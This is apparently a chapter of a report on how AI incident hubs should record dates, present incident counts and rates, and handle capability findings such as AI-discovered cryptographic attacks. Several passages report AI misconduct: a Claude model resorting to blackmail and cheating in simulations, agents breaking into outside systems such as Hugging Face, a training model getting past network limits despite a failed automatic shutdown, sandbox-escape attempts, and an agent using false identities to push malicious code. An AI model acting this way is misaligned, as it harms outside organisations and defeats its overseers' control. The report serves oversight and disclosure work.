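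Automated first sorting can cut the time before anyone sees a report, but its mistakes appear just as quickly. In April 2026 the OECD's monitor published an entry on research into Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations. The entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), is listed among the monitor's incidents and hazards, although no real-world harm occurred, according to its AI-generated summary. AIID's editors would probably file such a laboratory result as an issue, without an incident ID. Software is better used to put submissions in order, with a person deciding what to publish. That would save less time than full automation, but it would still reduce the repetitive work.

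Adding a date field for each step between an incident and its publication would take the least work. AIID already records the date of an incident and the publication date of each source, so anyone can calculate the total lag. Adding the dates of detection and of each notice would show how long each step took. In the Medicare case, readers could see that the breach went undetected for 54 days, that OpenAI then took 29 days to send its notice, and that the government took another 14 days to tell the public.

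Each date field needs a time zone and a source. The widely reported 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email runs from an American date to an Australian one, and the interval is 83 days in either country's time. Editors would also need to be able to enter "by 12 August" when the exact day is uncertain, and two dates when the parties disagree, as OpenAI and California do over the Hugging Face breach. The detection date will often be missing because only the developer knows it, so editors could leave that field visibly blank and ask the company to fill it in.

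## What incident counts lead the public to expect

Most people are more likely to see a total of AI incidents in a headline than to read a hub's date fields. In autumn 2026, the totals for misbehaving agents ranged from 19 to tens of thousands. A total can show that a problem is bigger than the few cases people have heard of, but it can also lead them to expect a level of danger that nobody has measured.

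### Four totals in two months

The largest figure came first, on 26 September, when Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Two weeks later, Manifold Security's ledger listed 59 cases across all companies. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. State lawyers wrote in the complaint that the company had admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", as quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

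| Total | Who counted | What they counted | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Unnamed sources who spoke to Madison Mills | Episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts | 26 September |
| 19 | OpenAI | Cases it had chosen to publish | 16 October |
| 59 | Manifold Security | Publicly reported incidents, at any company, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended | 30 October |
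| Over 80 | OpenAI, according to California | Times it lost control of its agents during testing | 16 November |

The second and fourth figures both describe OpenAI, but subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of cases the company withheld. One published case covers 27 faulty summaries and another covers a single uploaded file. California's lawyers may have used a different unit, and the attorney general treats the whole Hugging Face attack, with its roughly 700 agents, as one incident. Still, OpenAI had almost certainly found cases it hadn't published, since California's lawyers say the figure exceeds both the company's disclosures and what outside researchers had found.

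The Axios figure is much larger partly because it includes much milder events. Some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and most had caused no known harm. The sources also said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour can produce a very large total. Readers had no way to work out that rate. A total of 20,000 incidents, for example, would be a rate of 5% if they came from 400,000 test runs, but about four in 100,000 if they came from the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched.

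### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, and its allegations are untested in court. The first claim, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

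Hugging Face is the main example, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state also lists the software repository RubyGems, the German programmers' wiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. These details are a better guide to the seriousness of the problem than the figure of 80, because they show that many of the events reached outsiders.

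Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. His office said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson says in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) that the company has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The state points to the Australian Medicare portal in reply. Outsiders cannot judge which side is right without a public list of the 80 incidents.

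The penalty will also depend on how the court counts violations. California wants up to $2,500 for each one, along with an order to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost up to $200,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. If each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, that attack would cost up to $1.75 million. The court could also count misleading statements as violations.

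Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Unless the parties settle first, discovery might replace the total with a list of cases.

### How the numbers changed in the retelling

The complaint's figure changed within two days. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, Bonta called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". His office also described the events as cyber incidents. In *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, for the legal news service Law360, Grande (2026) referred to the Hugging Face hack and at least 80 *other* cyber incidents, which makes at least 81. Jordan Mills (2026) used the number 81 and described the incidents as hidden in the headline *California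 Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*. The article's summary includes the Hugging Face breach among the "undisclosed" incidents, although that breach was the best-known AI incident of the year.

The change from "lost control" to "cyber incident" matters much more than the extra incident. An agent can escape its operator's control without breaching anyone's security, as three of OpenAI's first six published cases show. IBTimes UK avoided this mistake by telling readers that the company had reported the cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

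The other figure's meaning began to shift in its original headline, which referred to security incidents, while Madison Mills wrote of steps that evaluators "would consider problematic". Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* added in its headline that "rogue AI" had triggered them, and its article omitted that most had caused no known harm. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* called them breaches and said they had risen rapidly over the past few weeks. Disclosures had risen in those weeks, but the Axios story dated the episodes only to "recent months". The Free Press Journal did keep the explanation that a low failure rate across many tests can add up to a large number, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*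 kept the main caveats about severity and failed attempts.

Commentators went further. Common Dreams repeated the total without mentioning the deliberate provocation or the lack of known harm in most cases. It quoted the economist Dean Baker, who responded to the news by saying "this is criminal activity and is being done for profit". That makes little sense for a failed attempt to get past a barrier in a test the company designed to provoke such attempts, though it might be arguable for the break-ins at other companies.

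These articles show how writers changed the figures, but they don't measure what readers concluded. An experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), gives some reason for concern. People rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100. The second rate is nearly twice as high, but the first is stated with a larger number of deaths. The experiment did not involve AI. Readers of the autumn totals had even less information than its participants to correct a first impression, because the totals came without a denominator.

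### Why a rising count can accompany falling risk

Mengesha and colleagues explain that an incident count combines three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm somebody reports. Roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded

An incident count can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because more reporters are looking. In autumn 2026, all three explanations were plausible for AI agents, and companies were also searching years of old records.

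Self-driving vehicles offer a cleaner example, because companies must report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose by 90%, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the researchers estimate that the vehicles' mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. A headline saying that crashes had nearly doubled would be accurate, but it would mislead readers about whether the vehicles were becoming safer. The mileage is less certain than the crash count, since the researchers extrapolated it from an industry association's annual figures and milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator.

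Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) is a widely available chart of yearly totals from the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2012 to 2024. Its notes warn that the database probably misses many events and that editors may revise past years, but they don't mention that the use of AI grew enormously over the period. A reader who relied on the warning about missing events would conclude that the danger was greater than the chart suggests, although the growth in use suggests it was smaller.

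### A method that separates harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts write out a question before counting. They call it SORT, after its *subject*, *opportunity* for harm, *risk event* and *timeframe*, and it takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For self-driving vehicles, the opportunity is a mile driven on American public roads and the risk event is a crash that injures someone or damages property.

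The analyst next estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports;
2. a calculation that combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statements;
3. a plausible range from experts;
4. no estimate at all, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

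The final result gets the confidence level of its weakest estimate. Once duplicates and false reports are removed, incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true harm can't be lower than the harm recorded.

The analyst then compares the two trends. If harm has grown faster than exposure, each use has become more harmful. If exposure has grown faster, each use has become less harmful. This gives four trajectories:

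| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | *Escalating*: needs urgent attention | *Concentrating*: fewer people face a worse risk and need targeted protection |
| Harm per use falling | *Mitigating*: safeguards may be working, so keep monitoring | *Receding*: continue what is working |

A fifth result, *unclassifiable*, covers cases where the evidence is too weak or a trend is nearly flat. To test how firm a classification is, the researchers repeatedly draw random values from within each estimate's margin of error and see which trajectory each draw produces. The self-driving case came out as mitigating in 91% of the draws.

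Comparing two periods reduces the effect of steady biases. If a source misses 80% of events in both years, the percentage change is still right. The comparison fails if the share of missed events changes, as it surely did for AI agents in 2026, when volunteers and companies began looking for incidents involving them.

### From 2 entries to 12

The AI Incident Database (AIID) holds 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 on chatbots' poor replies to American users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The OECD's monitor holds 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

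The entries don't support the conclusion that chatbots became six to ten times as dangerous in a year, though someone who saw only these numbers might draw it. The two AIID entries for 2024 are about individual suicides, but half of the 12 for 2025 report safety tests or describe patterns across many users. Adding up the harms described makes the comparison worse, because two entries about large groups push the total from 2 in 2024 to more than 10,000 in 2025.

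The researchers' own estimates give a very different picture:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | About 4 million | About 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a poor reply | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a poor reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

They classify the trajectory as mitigating. The chatbots handled conversations better on average, but so many more people turned to them that the number of poor replies still rose by about 1.6 million. A parent deciding whether a chatbot is safer than last year's needs the rate of poor replies, while a health service planning for the number of people affected needs the total.

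The evidence for the improvement is narrow because it depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own products. Errors in the estimated number of conversations matter less, since they affect harm and exposure alike and mostly cancel out of the rate. The finding also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. Google, whose Gemini had the second-largest share of users, had not released comparable data by May 2026. Companion apps could be worse, and they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile deaths.

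Only 59% of the random draws came out as mitigating, while 32% were unclassifiable and 10% escalating, which reflects some of this doubt. Given what is known, it is much more accurate to say that things are probably improving, based on one company's evidence, than to report a sixfold increase.

The method works poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try. The researchers could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams. Incidents involving a developer's own agents should be easier, since the developer has a record of every run. A hub could ask for the number of runs along with each batch of cases. The researchers say one question takes an hour or two, so a small staff could publish trends for a few dozen harms each year.

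### Ranking companies by their incidents

Manifold's ledger lists 23 incidents for OpenAI and 19 for Anthropic, together 71% of its 59 entries. These counts partly reflect disclosure and scrutiny, though readers could easily take them as a ranking of the most dangerous developers. Both companies searched their records and published more than their rivals did, and independent investigators spent much of the autumn following traces of OpenAI's agents in particular.

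Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks. At the first, 50 go wrong, and the company searches all its records and publishes half the cases. At the second, 200 go wrong, but the company searches only a tenth of its records and publishes half of what it finds. An incident database would list 25 incidents for the first company and 10 for the second, although the second company's agents went wrong four times as often.

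The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, four among 42 incidents, could also easily have arisen by chance, even if both had run the same number of agents and searched equally hard.

In June 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published its first figures on crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. Carmakers had reported 392 crashes over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Many headlines reported that Tesla accounted for about 70% of the crashes. The agency had warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers, because it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles on the road or the miles they had travelled. Manufacturers also differed in how they learned of crashes. Tesla's cars could transmit crash data automatically, while some competitors relied more on customer complaints.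 The company with the best detection was therefore likely to report the most crashes, however safe its cars were.

The figures were still worth publishing because they gave investigators a list of crashes to examine and let outsiders ask why mileage was missing. But the warning was in the notes, and most readers saw only Tesla's share of the crashes.

### Ten of 122

*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, cites a UK AI Security Institute figure that includes the number of test runs, so a rate can be calculated. In cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions affecting real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute reported 19 such actions in all, so the total still depends on whether one counts runs or actions. Investigators found no resulting harm.

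With only 122 runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. The institute had also given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do at their most capable. The agents were not ordinary commercial products, so the result does not estimate how often a customer's agent will misbehave.

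Anthropic also reported the number of runs when it reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It first reported three break-ins in about 141,000 runs, or about two per 100,000, and later found another in a batch it had left out. The UK rate is almost 4,000 times higher, but it measures something different. The UK researchers counted any unauthorised action in tests where the internet was open, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins in tests where the models weren't supposed to reach the internet at all. Similarly, Madison Mills cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model couldn't complete them without escaping.

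Rates like these are most useful for comparing a test with a later version of the same test. By October the institute had described new layers of network isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs. If it repeated the same tasks with those controls, a fall in the rate would be good evidence that the controls worked.

A tally can also count an event twice. In one of the institute's 19 actions, a software maintainer refused malicious code from an agent that had used false identities. This is probably the Mythos 5 episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, more than two months after the institute's 4 August report. A list compiled from announcements could easily include the two reports as separate incidents.

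### The lesson from vaccine reports

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System is the best-known example of people misreading a public count. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run it, and anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers also had to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever its apparent cause. Opponents of the vaccines then presented the number of reported deaths as the number of people the vaccines had killed.

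If 100 million people receive a harmless vaccine and about 1% of them would normally die within a year, roughly 19,000 will die of unrelated causes in the week after vaccination. Many deaths will therefore follow any large vaccination campaign, and the total is evidence of danger only if it exceeds the number expected without the vaccine.

But the same system caught a real danger. In April 2021, officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. This combination of symptoms was so unusual that even six cases were worth investigating. The unverified reports were valuable because experts looked into what each one described and compared the number of reports with the number they would normally expect.

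An AI hub faces a similar risk when it accepts allegations, as AIID does. If someone who harmed themselves had used a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may just have been one of the hundreds of millions who use chatbots. The hub should record the case either way. Finding out whether there are more such cases than chance would produce requires comparing their number with the number expected among chatbot users.

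### Did the rough totals do any good?

The strongest defence of rough totals is that they gave the public information that official channels had not. California's reporting office had said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold, and the companies had published only a fraction of the cases they were reviewing. When the Axios story appeared, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for urgent hearings with testimony from AI companies' executives and engineers. No exact figure was available, and waiting for one would have left lawmakers believing they knew of most cases.

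Much of the official scrutiny came before the incident totals and responded to one well-documented case, the Hugging Face breach. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a subpoena over the breach on 24 August, a month before the Axios story. The Iowa Attorney General's office joined a coalition that, because of the breach, called OpenAI's handling of its products an imminent risk to the members' states. Fifteen states other than California have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to Myrow, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide investigation after it.

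California's own figure also came out of this scrutiny. Bonta was already investigating Hugging Face when OpenAI told his office about the other losses of control. The figure strengthened his argument that the breach was not an isolated accident.

The companies seem to have responded more to particular failures too. On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI got past its network limits and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware, a monitoring alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and training continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Engineers and regulators can tell from that account which safeguard to fix or ask about.

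Rough totals are most defensible as minimums that show the published cases are incomplete. "OpenAI has told California of more than 80 losses of control, most of which it has not described in public" would be a fair headline if the 80 include the published cases and are counted in the same unit. It would give officials a reason to demand the rest without suggesting that 80 measures how dangerous the company's models are. A hub that publishes a running total could print the definition, the date and the number of records searched beside it. If the developer has not supplied the number of records searched, the hub could write "unknown".

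## Whether the same hub should collect findings about what models can do

Ten of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs could be recorded both as incidents and as measurements of what models do under stated test conditions. Other capability findings involve no incident. On 1 September, for example, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An incident hub has to decide whether to collect announcements like this.

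### Why one hub might hold both

Incidents can show whether a skill measured in a laboratory also works outside it. The Hugging Face breach did this for the long cyber operations in the UK institute's tests. A hub that linked incident reports to test results would help readers judge how well tests predict what happens on real systems.

OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment has a similar purpose. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that OpenAI intends it partly to inform the debate about the pace of development by showing outsiders what advanced models can do.

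A separate database may also struggle to attract contributors. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the sources available to security analysts who track attacks on AI. One is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection of weaknesses in AI models. It listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, only two of them from 2025, while AIID had 1,366 incidents by March 2026. AVID covers weaknesses that let someone fool a model rather than skills the model has, but a small database of skills could stall just as easily.

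### How a finding differs from an incident

Incident forms are poorly suited to results like those in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The paper describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attacks on two cryptographic systems.

The first was HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most signatures now in use. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of roughly 67 million times.

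The second was a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), one of the most widely used ciphers. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. It also assumes the attacker can obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages of their choosing, far more than anyone could collect.

Neither attack affects a system in use, yet the OECD's monitor has two entries on the research. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classes the research as a hazard. The software's explanation is that future quantum computers combined with AI could break Bitcoin's cryptography, although neither attack was on Bitcoin. OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) groups the research with the attacks on Hugging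 Face and another company, Modal Labs, and calls them all incidents. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's model had compromised a system in use.

An editor handling an incident has to establish the facts of a single event, but a capability finding implies that the same test would give a similar result again, so the test conditions are part of the finding. For AES, those conditions included about $100,000 of computing and a lot of encouragement. At first the model kept reporting that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It started looking for new ideas only after a researcher wrote that models give up on such problems because they think them impossible. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the skill.

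The two attacks also needed different kinds of checking. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version to see whether it recovers the key. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls this "extremely easy" but warns that subtler results like the AES attack are much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert often still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, which the model had discovered in a week. AIID's editors are used to judging whether a source supports a claim about an event, but few of them could verify a result like the AES attack.

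Secrecy is the hardest difference to manage between incident entries and capability entries. An incident entry can leave out how an agent got in and still be useful to most readers. A capability entry has to include the method for other people to repeat the test, but attackers may then be able to use it.

### Borrowing the rules for software flaws

Computer security has a routine for information that is dangerous to publish, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. It usually has five steps:

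1. *Private notice.* The finder confirms that the flaw is real and tells only the people who maintain the software. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer other than the finder must first review the report.
2. *Embargo.* Both sides keep the flaw secret while the maintainers work on it. Some finders set a time limit, such as Anthropic's 90 days. OpenAI sets none by default. In OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company explains that it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix.
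3. *Identifier.* The flaw receives a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list.
4. *Fix.* The maintainers release a corrected version, and users install it.
5. *Publication.* The finder or the maintainers describe the flaw. OpenAI usually waits for the maintainers' consent, but it may publish without it if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainers don't respond.

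Anthropic followed much of this routine with HAWK. It told the designers in June, asked academics to check the work and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the attack and posted it to the public mailing list of NIST, which was running the competition HAWK had entered. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day because possible repairs would have made it too large or too slow to compete, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The case was easy because Anthropic had only one group to notify and nobody was using HAWK.

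The routine transfers less well when the finding is that a model has become good at something. If a model can break into networks, everyone who runs a network is affected, and no single maintainer can repair them all. The developer can hold back the model instead of the report, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber capabilities, but that gives defenders time only until someone else's model catches up. An embargo on a software flaw ends when the fix arrives, but no equivalent event would end an embargo on a finding about a model's skill. Assigning an identifier is the easiest step to copy, because people can refer to a numbered finding while its details stay secret.

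### The cryptography findings of late 2026

The hardest cases so far combine a new model capability with a flaw in widely used systems. In November and December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed two sets of cryptographic findings that the public easily confused.

The first set was theoretical. In November Anthropic privately told several cryptographers about research by unreleased Claude models, partly at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. The main result was a quantum-computer attack on problems involving lattices, which are many-dimensional grids of points. Two of NIST's new *post-quantum* standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on these problems. The method beats existing attacks only for keys much longer than any in use. Running it would take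 more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*.

Anthropic published the papers on 30 November with a link to an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group's 21 cryptographers found no practical danger to the standards. By then, news of the papers had leaked despite the embargo. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, dates the first speculation to 25 November. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of a paper's title, and by the next morning someone had worked out the original.

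Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the secret for causing "unnecessary panic". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on the people who speculated instead of waiting, and considers the outside review the important part of the story. Glazer has a point about this paper, which turned out to be harmless. But Anthropic wanted outside experts to confirm that before it published, and they needed time. Anthropic would have done better to announce at the start that a review was under way and when it would end.

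The second set concerns cryptography in use today. On 2 December the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

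The companies also published a plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't calculate the disclosure lag. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks.

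The companies reportedly told the government more than they told the public. According to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of an Axios story, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematical problems that encryption relies on. The companies had not broken existing systems but thought they might be close to being able to with enough computing power.

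The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). He also saw no immediate danger.

HeadTopics also reports that the NSA had asked the two companies to leave this research to small, tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) concludes that the companies appear to be continuing the research.

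Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues for careful disclosure without slowing research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) bases this on the idea that testing a system hard makes it stronger. No one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she does not think current encryption is failing, but wants organisations to have defences they can adapt.

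The companies' experience supports her on the second point. Two rivals found weaknesses separately within months, so a third laboratory probably could too, although the statement doesn't make clear whether the two found the same ones. Her argument works better against a full halt than against the narrower request that HeadTopics describes, which would have let small teams continue. Under that request, fewer people would know the details, which would reduce the risk of a leak like the one that quickly followed a briefing in November. However, fewer cryptographers could help judge the danger.

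### Counting solved problems

Most of the evidence the public has seen of these skills comes from mathematics, often reported as a total. These totals have the same weakness as incident counts, because they depend on what is listed.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. The answer was 32 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The wave included the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models in November.

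Ranking problems by mentions in papers has an advantage, since mathematicians wrote most of those papers with no thought of testing AI. It also allows a fair comparison with earlier decades, when mathematicians rarely solved problems of this kind. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which undercuts the common belief that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

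The ranking favours famous problems, large fields and conjectures that other papers take as assumptions. Famous problems are also the ones AI companies have most reason to attempt. The 32% is therefore a poor guide to how many of an ordinary mathematician's problems AI would solve. Anyone repeating the count should rank problems using only papers from before the period begins, because a newly solved problem attracts papers about its solution, which could lift it into the top 100 and inflate the share.

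Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions on 30 November, four days after its launch. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences and that some agents had proved wrongly translated versions of the question. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that such a total can keep growing because anyone can generate open problems at will, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of pi, and that most of these problems teach nobody anything.

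A list of open problems can also understate progress. The October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) marks only six of the 500 as having a claimed solution under review, but it keeps problems resolved in earlier editions separately. Because unsolved problems replace the resolved ones, the main list will always look mostly unsolved.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* asks the mathematicians who contribute problems to rate how notable a solution would be, from moderate interest within a subfield to a major breakthrough. They also estimate how many people have seriously tried to solve each problem. Readers would learn much more from a total broken down this way than from the single figure 2,616.

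Few tallies of what models can do include failed attempts. *Slopocalypse*, a critical post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, reports that OpenAI released 722 papers after applying a model to about 4,000 open problems. If each paper settled one problem, the model succeeded on about 18% of them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants similar information from AI companies, including which systems they tried to break, which ones they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack is useful to a defender only if the attacker tried hard. The AES case shows how easily a half-hearted test can miss something a model can do.

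### What a combined hub would need

A hub could hold both incidents and findings about what models can do if it gave each its own entry type and counted them separately. When an event is both, as at Hugging Face, the editors could create one entry of each type and link them. AIID's "issues" are the closest existing category, but they cover dangers, and a model can show a skill, such as proving a theorem, without creating a danger.

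Every capability entry would also need fields for the test conditions. The table gives some of these conditions for the HAWK attack and the weaknesses announced in December.

| Field | HAWK attack | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| Target | A proposed signature scheme, not in use | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
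| Effort | About 60 hours and $100,000 of computing | Not public |
| Human help | Occasional guidance from a researcher outside the specialty | Not public |
| First notice | HAWK's designers, in June | US government, date withheld |
| How others can check | Run the published code | They can't yet |

The second column is mostly blank, but readers can still use it to separate the announcement from the rumours around it and to see what to ask for later. The blanks are why the hub would need a restricted tier. The public part of a restricted entry could give the entry's number, the type of system affected, who holds the details, why they are withheld and when that decision will be reviewed. For the December weaknesses, mid-2027 would be a sensible first review date, because the two companies expect to have moved their own systems by then. The details should probably stay secret for longer if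 many other organisations have not moved theirs.

The hub doesn't need to store the dangerous details, and leaving them out would make it a less attractive target for thieves. The company could keep the report and give the hub a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. When the company releases the report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the text. In his post, Hoskinson made the mistake of hashing only a title, so anyone who guessed the title could check the guess. The company can prevent this by adding a long string of secret random characters before calculating the code, then revealing the string along with the report.

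## Who runs the hub, who pays and who is protected

A hash lets a company prove later that it has not altered a secret report, but it gives the company no reason to write a candid one. Any company or engineer who reports a failure takes a risk, and a hub will receive few useful reports unless it can reduce that risk. Whether readers believe what it publishes depends partly on who funds the hub. American aviation has worked for fifty years on reducing the risk of reporting.

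### How aviation persuades people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

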